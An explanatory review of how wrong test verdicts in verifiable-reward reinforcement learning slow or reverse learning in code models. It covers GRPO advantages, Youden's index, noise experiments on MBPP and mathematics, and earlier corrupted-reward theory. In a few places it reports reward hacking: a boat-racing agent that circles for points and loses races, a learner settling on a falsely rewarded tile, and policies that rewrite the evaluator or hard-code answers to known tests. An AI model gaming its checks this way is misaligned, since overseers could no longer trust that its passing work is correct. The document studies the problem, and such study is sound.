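# How errors in test-based rewards affect reinforcement learning of code models

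## How do tests become a reward, and in what ways can the reward be wrong?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model using scores from a computer program instead of a human rater. In mathematics, the scoring program usually compares a final number with an answer key. For code models, which write programs from descriptions in ordinary language, it runs the model's code against a set of tests and rewards the model when the tests pass. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of scoring errors, credits the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making RLVR popular. The method is appealing because the reward takes little computation and needs no human annotation, and many researchers thought it was hard to game.

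However, test results are sometimes wrong. A test suite covers only a few of the endless possible inputs, and the person or language model that wrote it may have gotten some of the expected outputs wrong. As a result, some incorrect programs pass and some correct ones fail, but training treats every result as correct.

### From a problem to an update

The model being trained is called the policy. Given a problem, it defines a probability distribution over programs. For example, problem 806 in MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems, a collection of short exercises) asks for a function that returns the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The policy samples a group of programs for this problem, eight in many experiments. Each program, together with any reasoning before it, is called a rollout. Because sampling is random, the rollouts usually differ.

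Software then extracts the code from each rollout and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty programs can do no damage. For each test, it calls the function on the test's input and compares the result with the expected output. It also stops programs that run too long. The verifier is whatever turns these results into a reward. An all-pass reward is 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 for any other. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) instead used a pass-rate reward, the fraction of tests a program passes.

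The reward does not act on the policy directly. Most experiments on faulty tests use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout with the others for the same problem. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, the mean and standard deviation are taken over the whole group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The update changes the model's weights to make rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero. Training then moves to other problems, and the policy samples a new group when training returns to this one.

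If rewards are only 0 or 1, a rollout's advantage depends only on whether the verifier accepts it and on p, the share of its group that the verifier accepts. An accepted rollout gets √((1−p)/p) and a rejected one gets −√(p/(1−p)), so an accepted rollout gets a large positive advantage when few others in its group are accepted. If all the rollouts pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The formula doesn't take into account whether the code is actually correct, so GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, as Gupta and Joshi note.

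### One problem, both errors

The reference solution to MBPP problem 806 has a bug. The program should return the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string, but Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that it overwrites the stored maximum with the latest count instead of keeping the larger of the two. It correctly returns 3 for "abCDEf" because the longest run is also the last. For "Aaa", it stores 1, replaces that with 0 at the next lowercase letter, and returns 0 instead of 1.

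MBPP has about three tests per problem, and Plesner and colleagues checked that the reference solutions pass all of them. The tests for problem 806 must therefore lack the edge case that would expose the bug. A rollout with the same bug also passes, making it a false positive, which is an incorrect program that the verifier accepts.

MBPP+, an extension with about 105 tests per problem, does include strings like "Aaa". But its expected outputs come from running the reference solution, so the expected output for "Aaa" is 0. Zhang counted 48 tests with wrong expected outputs among the 102 for this problem. Adding tests made the verdicts worse on this problem, because a correct rollout fails, which is a false negative, while a rollout that copies the reference's bug still passes.

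### What one error does to a group of eight

Suppose the policy writes eight programs and two are correct. The table gives the advantages under an all-pass reward with no error, with one false positive, and with one false negative.

| Verdicts | Accepted | Correct programs | Incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 2 of 8 | +1.73 each | −0.58 each |
| One false positive | 3 of 8 | +1.29 each | +1.29 for the accepted one, −0.77 for the other five |
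| One false negative | 1 of 8 | +2.65 for the accepted one, −0.38 for the rejected one | −0.38 each |

The false positive raises one wrong program's advantage from −0.58 to +1.29, so training makes its bug more common. The two correct programs are still reinforced, but a quarter less than they should be, and the buggy program receives a third of the group's total positive advantage. The other five wrong programs are penalized more than before.

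The false negative changes a correct program's advantage from +1.73 to −0.38, so training makes that program less likely, as it does the six wrong ones. The other correct program gets +2.65, so training still reinforces only correct code. But the false negative lowers the two correct programs' total advantage more than the false positive does. The total is 3.46 without errors, 2.58 with the false positive and 2.27 with the false negative. The false positive is worse in a different respect, because it makes a particular wrong program more likely.

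Errors can also create a training signal where there should be none, or remove one that should exist. If all eight programs are wrong, correct verdicts leave every advantage at zero, but a single false positive gives the accepted program an advantage of +2.65. If all eight are correct, a single false negative gives the rejected program an advantage of −2.65. If only one program is correct and the verifier rejects it along with the rest, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the correct program.

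### Error rates and Youden's index

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect programs that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct programs that it rejects. Because the two rates have different denominators, one false positive among six incorrect programs is an FPR of 17 percent, while one false negative among two correct programs is an FNR of 50 percent.

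The FPR differs from the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is one in three in the false-positive case above. Zhang reports this share as "leakiness" and "FP mass". It depends on the policy as well as on the tests. A weak policy writes so few correct programs that most accepted programs can be wrong even when the FPR is low.

Youden's index, J, combines the two rates:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

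Under an all-pass reward, a correct program receives 1 − FNR on average and an incorrect one receives FPR. J is the difference, 1 − FNR − FPR. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and negative when incorrect programs pass more often than correct ones. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the model learns only from this difference, which is why J determines the speed of learning in theories of random error.

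### Where the errors come from

False positives come mainly from tests that cover too little. Gupta and Joshi cite work that gave HumanEval, another set of short Python problems, 80 times as many tests, which cut measured success rates by as much as 28.9 percent. Tests for larger software tasks have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi also cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects. For 28.5 percent of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests.

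False negatives have more varied causes. One is a wrong expected output, as in problem 806. *EvalPlus Poster*, from the project that built MBPP+, lists 18 defects in HumanEval's reference solutions, affecting 11 percent of the problems. In one solution, a date checker lacks a pair of brackets. Python evaluates "and" before "or", so without them a condition meant for 30-day months rejects the 31st of any month, and the checker returns "False" for 31 December 1999. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a report on training models for mathematics and code, describes training problems whose official solution fails the supplied tests.

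Other tests are stricter than the problem statement. MBPP problem 639 requires removing names that start with a lowercase letter. Its reference solution also checks the letters after the first, a condition that is not in the statement, and code that follows the statement fails 38 of 111 extra tests. Problem 267 specifies whole numbers, but three of its extra tests use decimals. For problem 771, on balanced brackets, one extra test uses an empty string, and the statement does not specify whether that counts as balanced.

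Time limits reject programs that compute the right answer slowly, as Zhang found on problem 781. Such a rejection is an error only if speed was not part of the task. The sandbox can also fail for reasons unrelated to the program. For *Code-R1*, an open training pipeline that Jiawei Liu and Lingming Zhang published in 2025, the developer ganler tried several sandboxes and ran into timeouts from concurrent jobs and breaches of operating-system limits. The pipeline's documentation lists these failures as "false positives", but when they deny a correct program its reward, they are false negatives in the usual sense.

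Synthetic tests, whose inputs or expected outputs come from a language model, can stop wrong programs from passing but cause correct ones to fail. In the audit of software tasks, 61.9 percent of the tests that a language model wrote as repairs were defective and rejected the reference patch. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a milder case. On one problem, the generated tests caught a wrong program, but only with inputs so demanding that most correct solutions ran out of time. On two others, they caught wrong programs but also ran verified-correct code on inputs outside the specification. The remedy was to run known correct programs as controls and drop a small number of tests that many of these programs failed.

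### Errors that average out and errors that recur

An error rate doesn't show which programs are misjudged. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the answer or the problem, such as a keyword in the answer. The FPR and FNR stay constant throughout training if errors are random, but they can drift if errors are systematic, because the policy may learn to produce or avoid whatever triggers the errors. A rate measured before training may then not hold later.

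Ordinary test suites make systematic errors and repeat them, because the same program runs against the same tests and gets the same wrong verdict every time. Suppose two verifiers each have an FPR of 10 percent and no false negatives. The first has a one in ten chance of accepting any wrong program on each attempt. Over a hundred attempts, a given bug is rewarded about ten times and a correct program a hundred times, and this difference trains the policy to avoid the bug. The second verifier always accepts the same tenth of wrong programs and rejects the rest. A bug in that tenth is rewarded every time, just like correct code, so further sampling can't distinguish the two.

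Most noise experiments have studied errors that are closer to random, because flipping verdicts at random gives exact control of the error rate. The code experiments in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems. An independent random draw determined whether each rollout's verdict was flipped. Plesner and colleagues flipped single test results in some runs and every result for a whole group in others. But they drew the errors anew each time a problem came up, and they state that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots. Their results therefore may not hold for a fixed test suite with a missing edge case.

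A persistent false positive is dangerous only if the policy writes programs that trigger it. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce it. A bug that the tests miss is harmless if the policy almost never writes it, but a common one can be rewarded from the start of training. This can happen without deliberate cheating. Some policies learn to rewrite the evaluator or hard-code the answers to known tests, but the false positives that Zhang studied look like genuine attempts that are wrong.

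Systematic errors are not always persistent. On an overloaded machine, for example, slow programs time out more often than fast ones, but a program that times out on one run may pass on the next.

### What "correct" means in the experiments

Measuring these rates requires knowing which programs are correct. For code, experimenters usually approximate this with a reference verdict, the result of a test suite that they trust more than the one that determines the reward. Zhang used the extra tests of MBPP+ as the reference. Plesner and colleagues used MBPP's own three tests, and they caution that the verdicts they call "error-free" do not establish correctness on every input.

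A false-positive rate can be about double the true rate if it counts every program that a stronger test suite rejects as wrong. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small code model, on 250 MBPP problems and then examined all 2,821 rollouts that the original tests had rewarded and the extra tests rejected. Only 47.6 percent were verifiably wrong, with a 95 percent interval of 36 to 60 percent, which is wide because the cases cluster on particular problems. Zhang attributed the rest to causes such as faulty expected outputs, invalid inputs and time limits. Egashira and colleagues avoided this problem by training their models on sums of decimal numbers instead of code, since a computer can check every sum exactly.

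## When does random error slow learning, and when does it reverse it?

A verifier that makes random errors is still useful if J is above zero, because correct programs then pass more often than incorrect ones. *Rate or Fate?*, which Ali Rad and four colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, expresses this idea as an equation for how accuracy changes during GRPO training. In the equation, random errors slow learning when J is positive, halt it when J is zero and reverse it when J is negative. The paper also makes a stronger claim, that errors change only the rate of learning while J is positive, so the policy ends up as accurate as it would have been with perfect verdicts. Its experiment on code supports the threshold at J = 0 better than it supports this stronger claim.

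### Earlier theory of wrong rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied what a learner can achieve when the reward it observes may differ from the one its designers intended. In their model, an agent moves between states, and a corruption function turns the true reward of each state into an observed one. One of their examples is an agent in a boat-racing game that got a high score by circling a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, but lost every race.

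A "no free lunch" theorem shows that, without an assumption about how rewards are corrupted, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs any environment whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 with a mirror image, in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption is adjusted so that the observed rewards stay the same. An agent can't distinguish the two environments, so it behaves identically in both, and any behavior that raises its true reward in one lowers it by the same amount in the other.

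A test suite that tends to pass incorrect programs and fail correct ones is the mirror image of a good one. Pass and fail results alone don't show which of the two is in use, so finding the sign of J requires outside information, such as programs already known to be correct.

Limiting the corruption to a few states doesn't solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues built a small grid world in which one tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, while one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, settled on the false tile. With one goal tile, its average observed reward after a million steps was 0.92, but its true reward was below 0.01. An agent that chose at random among the high-reward tiles earned a true reward of up to 0.38 with one goal tile and 0.77 with four, because it often landed on a goal tile. Everitt and colleagues also proved that an agent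 can learn the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward from enough other states, or from one known to be safe.

The false tile is a persistent error, since it returns the same wrong reward on every visit. Random errors are easier to handle. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) assumes random errors and proves that Q-learning still finds the best policy if it corrects its rewards for known flip rates. When rewards take two values, it needs at most on the order of 1/J² times as many samples. By that bound, a J of 0.5 requires up to about four times as many samples, and a J of 0.1 up to about a hundred times. This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because that theorem doesn't assume that errors are random.

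### From verdicts to a direction of learning

Rad and colleagues analysed GRPO without any correction. In the simplest version of their model, the policy faces a single problem and every program it writes is either correct or incorrect. Let p be the probability that a program is incorrect, and let q be the share of all programs that the verifier accepts. (The advantage formula in the previous section used p for the accepted share.) Weighting the two classes' acceptance rates by their shares gives:

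q = (1 − p)(1 − FNR) + p · FPR = (1 − FNR) − J · p

In a large group, the advantages from the previous section become (1 − q)/√(q(1 − q)) for an accepted program and −q/√(q(1 − q)) for a rejected one, where √(q(1 − q)) is the standard deviation of the rewards. A correct program is accepted with probability 1 − FNR and rejected otherwise. Weighting the two advantages by these probabilities gives the average for a correct program, and the same step with FPR gives the average for an incorrect one:

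- correct: J · p / √(q(1 − q))
- incorrect: −J · (1 − p) / √(q(1 − q))

The difference between them is the advantage gap:

gap = J / √(q(1 − q))

For example, suppose a quarter of the policy's programs are correct, so p is 0.75. With perfect verdicts, q is 0.25 and the gap is 2.31, which matches the group of eight in the previous section (+1.73 against −0.58). With an FPR of 20 percent and an FNR of 10 percent, q rises to 0.375 and the gap shrinks to 1.45, still in favor of correct programs.

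The denominator is always positive, so the gap has the same sign as J. This doesn't depend on the group being large. A program always gets a higher advantage if it is accepted than if it is rejected, regardless of which other programs in its group are accepted. Correct and incorrect programs differ only in how often they are accepted, and J is that difference.

The next step is to find how p changes. The model represents the policy's tendency to write incorrect programs by the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). With a learning rate of η, an average update lowers the log-odds by η · p(1 − p) · gap. The factor p(1 − p) appears because the policy learns from the contrast between correct and incorrect programs, and there is little contrast when nearly all programs are of one kind. Converting a change in log-odds into a change in probability brings in the same factor again. If t counts updates, the result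 is:

dp/dt = −η · J / √(q(1 − q)) · p²(1 − p)²

When p is strictly between 0 and 1, everything on the right apart from the minus sign and J is positive. If J is positive, p falls towards 0 and the policy improves. If J is negative, p rises towards 1 and more training makes the policy worse. If J is zero, the equation predicts no change.

In real training, a policy still moves when J is zero, because each group is a small random sample. Rad and colleagues compare this movement to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a small population. The random movement weakens as groups get larger. It also matters when J is small but positive, because systematic improvement grows in proportion to J times the number of updates, while random movement grows with the square root of that number. The number of updates needed for the improvement to stand out therefore grows as 1/J², the same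 power as in the bound of Wang and colleagues.

The full model divides programs into several correct and several incorrect "modes", or recurring ways of solving a problem. Adding these modes multiplies the speed of learning by a positive factor, so its direction doesn't change. The model predicts that when J is positive, the correct mode that was most common at the start crowds out the other correct ones, while the remaining incorrect programs spread evenly over their modes. When J is negative, the policy collapses onto a single incorrect mode. These results assume that every incorrect program is equally likely to be accepted, so they don't cover a bug that always passes.

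### How much slower learning becomes

Rad and colleagues summarise the slowdown as a factor of 1/J, so that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. Their own equation gives a more complicated answer, because errors change the denominator as well. Relative to perfect verdicts, the speed of learning is:

J · √(p(1 − p)) / √(q(1 − q))

Gupta and Joshi note that scaling by J alone is exact only for versions of GRPO that subtract the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation.

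If the FPR and FNR are both 25 percent, J is 0.5. Learning then runs at exactly half of full speed when p is 0.5, about a third when p is 0.1, and about a ninth when p is 0.01. Solving the equation shows that cutting the failure rate on a problem from 90 to 10 percent takes 2.4 times as many updates as it would with perfect verdicts, and cutting it from 90 to 1 percent takes 4.4 times as many.

The slowdown grows because false negatives keep occurring after the policy has become good. Late in training, the equation has two different solutions:

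- with false negatives: p ≈ √(FNR(1 − FNR)) / (η · J · t)
- without false negatives: p ≈ 4 / (η² · J · t²)

Cutting p to a tenth takes ten times as many updates in total in the first case, but only about 3.2 times as many in the second. False positives don't change the second pattern, although they lower J and so make p larger at any given time.

Without false negatives, the verifier rejects only incorrect programs, so rejections become rare once nearly all programs are correct. The standard deviation of the rewards then shrinks, and dividing by it increases the penalty for each remaining mistake. When one program in a hundred is incorrect and verdicts are perfect, a rejected program gets an advantage of −9.9. If the verifier also rejects a tenth of the correct programs, rejections are more common, the advantage is only −2.9, and most of the penalized programs are correct.

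These figures assume large groups. In a group of eight, the only rejected program gets −2.65 however rare mistakes are, so the penalty stops growing once mistakes are much rarer than one in eight. From then on, p falls only as 1/t even with perfect verdicts. The slowdown from wrong verdicts also levels off. With groups of eight and an FPR and FNR of 25 percent, late learning is about 2.6 times slower than with perfect verdicts, fairly close to the factor of two that Rad and colleagues suggest.

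### Problems that the policy never solves

The factor p²(1 − p)² is zero when p is 1, so a problem that the policy never solves stays unsolved. With perfect verdicts, every program in its groups fails, so the groups give no signal. False positives make training move probability from one wrong program to another, since there is no correct program to reinforce.

Language models rarely give a correct program a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability has nearly the same effect. If a policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a correct program less than 1 percent of the time. Learning is fastest when the policy succeeds on half its attempts, both with perfect verdicts and when the rates of false positives and false negatives are equal. Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can make existing solutions more common but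 can't reliably create new ones.

That conclusion holds less strictly for a real network than for the equation, which treats each problem separately. A language model uses the same weights for all problems, so training on one can make a correct program for another more likely. The second problem's success rate can therefore rise from zero without any correct rollout on that problem.

### The code experiment

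Rad and colleagues tested the theory in the experiment introduced in the previous section, which trained Qwen2.5-3B with randomly flipped verdicts on Python problems from the open dataset OpenR1. They used GRPO with groups of eight, an all-pass reward and no KL penalty (a term that keeps the policy close to a reference model). They ran each setting five times, and each run lasted 1,410 updates, or two passes over the data. The table gives the share of 594 validation problems that the policy solved on its first attempt. The untrained model solved about 12.8 percent.

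| J | FPR | FNR | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change agrees with the theory in every row. The policy improved in all the settings with a positive J, even when the verifier rejected 70 percent of correct programs. At a J of zero, it barely changed, gaining 0.6 points, or about four validation problems. The size of the gains also roughly follows J. At a J of 0.7, the policy kept 73 percent of the gain from error-free training. At a J of 0.3, it kept 40 percent with one verifier and 23 percent with another whose only errors were false positives.

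The collapse at a J of −0.1 fits the equation less well. For a problem that the policy solves 13 percent of the time, the advantage gap at this J is only about a fifteenth as large as with perfect verdicts, so the equation predicts a slow decline. Instead, the policy lost nearly all its accuracy, a drop larger than the gain from perfect verdicts.

Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing policy may write longer responses, which hit the 4,000-token limit and receive a reward of zero. This would add false negatives and push J down further. Shared weights are another possible explanation, because learning to solve problems requires many skills, but a single bad habit, such as producing malformed code, can break the programs for every problem at once. Either way, a single setting with J below zero supports the predicted reversal but doesn't confirm its predicted speed.

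The sixth row is also the only one in which the verifier is worse than chance. Its test suite accepts 60 percent of incorrect programs and rejects half of the correct ones, which makes it far worse than most of the suites described in the previous section. If errors are random, ordinary error rates should leave J well above zero.

### Whether errors leave the destination unchanged

The experiment can't settle the claim about final accuracy, because noisier runs should be behind after 1,410 updates whether errors only slow learning or also lower the highest accuracy the policy can reach. Accuracy was still rising in the runs with a positive J, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about where it would have ended. Distinguishing the two explanations would require training until accuracy stops rising.

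A training run can also be too short to reveal a slowdown. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* describes training a model of about one billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

This 2026 study found no measurable loss after 80 updates in its only usable run with 10 percent of verdicts flipped, although that flip rate gives a J of 0.8, which should slow learning by about a fifth.

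With a fixed training budget, slower learning produces a less accurate model. The late-time formula predicts that, after the same number of updates, a policy trained with a verifier whose FPR and FNR are both 25 percent will fail 3.6 times as often as one trained with a verifier whose rates are both 5 percent. The two policies would reach the same accuracy only with unlimited training.

A KL penalty changes the destination itself, according to Rad and colleagues' own analysis. The penalty pulls p back towards p_ref, the failure rate of the reference policy, which is usually the model before training. With β as the strength of the penalty, it adds this term to the equation for dp/dt:

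−β · p(1 − p) · [log(p/(1 − p)) − log(p_ref/(1 − p_ref))]

With the penalty, training settles where the push from the rewards balances the pull toward the reference policy. Random errors weaken only the push, so the policy settles closer to the reference policy. For example, if a reference policy solves a problem 25 percent of the time, training with perfect verdicts and a given penalty might raise this to 68 percent. With the same penalty but an FPR and FNR of 25 percent each, the policy settles at 47 percent, and further training doesn't help.

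When J is negative, the penalty prevents complete collapse, but the policy still ends up worse than the reference model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, with perfect verdicts, GRPO's success rate converges to a fixed point above the reference model's.

Rad and colleagues' equation has one balance point in the example above, but it can have three when the penalty is weak and the reference policy almost always fails. This contradicts their statement that there is always exactly one. When there are three, a policy that starts from the reference stays stuck near it, even if the verdicts are perfect and the policy can produce a correct solution.

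The theory also leaves out differences between models. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Lv and colleagues trained models on mathematics questions with PPO, a method related to GRPO, and reversed the rewards for a random share of the questions. With 40 percent reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 percent on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.9 percent without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 percent reversed, although the equation predicts slower learning and no collapse at that error rate (an average J of 0.4).

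Those experiments also show why an average J can mislead. If a question's rewards are all reversed, its J is −1, and the equation for that question predicts that the policy will get worse. Qwen2.5-7B still improved overall, presumably because what it learned from the other questions carried over. In ordinary test suites, J can also be negative for individual problems, such as MBPP problem 806 with its faulty extended tests, even if J is high for the suite as a whole.

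Rad and colleagues also held both error rates fixed. If the rates change during training, as they can when errors are systematic, the equation gives only the current direction of learning, and a verifier's J may start positive but later fall to zero or below.

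## How much random error can code training absorb, and does its pattern matter?

The equation in the previous section treats wrong verdicts as independent. Errors can also affect many programs at once, for example when a test has a wrong expected output. Plesner and colleagues compared the two cases on short Python problems. Inverting all the test results for 20 percent of groups lowered their main model's score by less than one point on average. Inverting individual test results, or the results for individual programs, at a rate of only 10 percent lowered it by roughly two to five points.

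### Four ways to flip a test result

The experiment used 374 MBPP problems for training and 90 for validation, each with three tests. The main models were Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B. For each problem, the model generated 16 programs, and each program's reward was the share of tests it passed. A response without a properly marked block of code received −0.25 instead.

The test results for one group form a grid with a row for each program and a column for each test. Plesner and colleagues flipped passes to fails and fails to passes with probability p, in four patterns:

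- **Single cells:** each result in the grid flips independently.
- **Whole rollouts:** all three results for a program flip together.
- **One test for the whole group:** a test's results flip for all 16 programs.
- **The whole group:** every result in the grid flips.

In each pattern, every result has the same chance p of being wrong, so the FPR and FNR both equal p and J is 1 − 2p. The flips affected only the training reward, and the validation scores came from the real tests. Training ran for 260 steps with 48 problems per step, so each problem came up about 33 times, and the flips were new each time.

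### Losses from flipping whole groups

The most thorough results are for Qwen3 8B with whole-group flips. The table gives the average share of validation tests passed at two fixed checkpoints late in training. The untrained model scored 0.487.

| Groups flipped | Runs | Late score | Difference from no flips, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | |
| 5% | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
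| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 15% | 4 | 0.885 | −0.5 (−2.7 to +1.7) |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 25% | 4 | 0.876 | −1.4 (−3.5 to +0.8) |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

The average loss stays below one point at error rates up to 20 percent, then reaches two points at 30 percent and more than eight at 40 percent. But even at the low rates, the intervals include losses of about three or four points. They also cover only the variation between training runs, not the choice of validation problems. Each of the 90 problems is worth 1.1 points, so a different set could give different results. If each run is scored at its best checkpoint instead, the losses at 25 and 30 percent are 1.7 and 2.1 points, and both intervals exclude zero.

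A stricter measure counts only programs that pass all three tests. On this measure, Qwen3 8B solved 81.4 percent of problems on the first attempt after clean training, 81.0 percent after training with 30 percent of groups flipped, and 75.6 percent with 40 percent flipped. Given 16 attempts, it solved 89.4 percent both after clean training and with 40 percent flipped. With 40 percent flipped, the model could therefore still solve as many problems, but less reliably. These figures come from two runs per setting, each at its best checkpoint.

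An earlier version of the paper concluded that training tolerates up to 15 percent noise with no significant loss. The latest revision adds runs, reports scores at fixed checkpoints and states that the results do not establish a general threshold. It also no longer treats a toy two-variable optimization problem as evidence that noise might help training. With 40 percent of groups flipped, Qwen3 4B had originally beaten the 8B model, 0.804 to 0.769, but the added runs raised the 8B average to 0.817 and put it ahead.

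Some of the improvement doesn't depend on correct verdicts. With half the groups flipped, test results carry no information about correctness, yet the best checkpoints still averaged 0.599, compared with 0.487 for the untrained model. One likely reason is that the flips didn't change the −0.25 penalty, so training kept favoring responses that contained code. Early responses sometimes ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, and learning to finish raises the score. The small drops in score at low flip rates may therefore overstate how well the policy learns correctness from noisy tests.

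Losses were much larger at a similar J in the code experiment in *Rate or Fate?*, where policies kept 40 percent or less of the clean gain at a J of 0.3, while Qwen3 8B kept 95 percent at a J of 0.4. The two experiments differ in their models, problems and rewards, and *Rate or Fate?* flipped each rollout separately. Timing probably matters too, because accuracy in *Rate or Fate?* was still rising when training ended. Qwen3 8B had largely stopped improving by the late checkpoints, which gave slower runs time to catch up.

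### Why scattered errors do more damage

Flipping a whole group changes each reward from r to 1 − r. The group's mean changes from m to 1 − m, so a program that was above the mean by some amount is now below it by the same amount. The standard deviation stays the same. Every advantage therefore keeps its size and changes its sign. Since this happens with probability p, the expected advantages are:

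E[A′] = (1 − p) · A + p · (−A) = (1 − 2p) · A

Each group is ranked either correctly or exactly backwards, so with 20 percent of groups flipped, the expected signal is 60 percent of the clean one and still points in the right direction.

Training visits each problem 33 times, so the correct rankings can outweigh the reversed ones. At a flip rate of 20 percent, about 7 of those visits have reversed rankings, and almost no problem has a majority of them reversed. By the binomial distribution, the share of problems with such a majority is still below 1 percent at a flip rate of 30 percent but reaches about 12 percent at 40 percent. This may help explain why the scores fall so sharply between those two rates.

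The factor 1 − 2p is exact only if every response contains code, because the penalty for missing code doesn't flip, and if clipping has no effect. This experiment used several GRPO updates per batch, and clipping limits the incentive for those updates to move a response's probability far from its value at sampling. The limit works differently for positive and negative advantages, so a reversed group no longer cancels a correct one exactly.

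A program's expected reward is p + (1 − 2p)r in all four patterns, whether rollouts flip separately or as a whole group. However, GRPO normalizes the rewards that a group actually receives, and the mix of errors in those rewards varies from group to group. If 10 percent of rollouts flip independently, 81 percent of groups of 16 contain at least one flipped rollout, whereas whole-group flips at the same rate affect only 10 percent of groups.

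The difference is clearest when all 16 programs are correct. Flipping the whole group gives every program a reward of 0, so every advantage is zero and the error does no harm. Flipping one rollout gives that program an advantage of −3.75 (using the sample standard deviation, as this experiment's code did), so training penalizes correct code. Flipping a single cell lowers the program's reward only from 1 to 2/3, but it also gives an advantage of −3.75 because the reward difference is divided by a small standard deviation. As the policy improves, more of its groups are uniformly correct, so scattered errors do more of this damage.

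Flipping one test's result for the whole group should do little harm. Suppose each program passes either all three tests or none. After one test flips, the correct programs score 2/3 and the incorrect ones 1/3, so the correct programs still rank higher and normalization restores the advantages to full size. The ranking reverses only if at least two of the three tests flip, which happens in 2.8 percent of groups when each test's flip probability p is 10 percent.

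The measured scores fit this account. The table shows the best and final validation scores with a flip rate of 10 percent.

| Pattern | Qwen3 8B, best / final (runs) | GLM4 9B, best / final (runs) |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.900 / 0.884 (4) | 0.905 / 0.884 (3) |
| Whole group | 0.891 / 0.883 (6) | 0.900 / 0.895 (3) |
| One test for the whole group | 0.893 / 0.881 (2) | 0.891 / 0.869 (1) |
| Whole rollouts | 0.864 / 0.863 (2) | 0.866 / 0.835 (1) |
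| Single cells | 0.854 / 0.852 (2) | 0.875 / 0.864 (1) |

Both models had higher best and final scores under the two patterns with errors shared across the group than under the two with separate errors. This consistency makes the direction of the difference fairly convincing, but one or two runs per setting are too few to estimate its size precisely.

### Language models as judges

Random flips don't depend on what the program contains. To produce more realistic errors, Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests during training with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. Qwen3 8B reached a best validation score of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 for clean training.

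Both judges approved more than 90 percent of passing results, but the smaller one also approved much more failing code. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its approvals that are correct) with recall (the share of passing results it approves), ranged from about 0.72 to 0.85 during training. A verifier that flips 30 percent of verdicts at random has an F1 score of 0.77 when 70 percent of the results are passes. By that measure, the small judge was no worse than random flips at 30 percent, yet the policy lost about 20 points when trained with the judge and about two when trained with whole-group flips at that rate.

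A judge's mistakes depend on the program. Both judges ran at temperature zero, which removes random sampling, so a judge that misgraded a program once would usually misgrade it again. That could explain the gap, but the experiment can't isolate the cause. Each judge was used in only one training run, and its error rates describe only the programs written by the policy it trained. The surviving records also don't show how each run scored responses without code.

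### Tolerance in mathematics

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) made the best-known claim that training can tolerate a lot of random error, in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. In the experiment described in the previous section, they reversed the rewards for all four answers to a randomly chosen share of 57,000 mathematics questions. With 40 percent of questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from about 5 to 72 percent, about four points below its score when no rewards were reversed. Training collapsed when they reversed the rewards for half of the questions.

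Lv and colleagues chose this pattern because they expected separate flips to do little except slow training. The MBPP results suggest the opposite, at least for GRPO and a fixed budget. Lv and colleagues used PPO, which compares an answer's reward with a second network's prediction instead of the group's mean, so the derivation above doesn't apply exactly. Their experiment also provides little evidence about repeated errors. At 128 questions per step, the 150 steps they plotted cover about a third of the data, so the policy would not have trained on the same reversed question twice.

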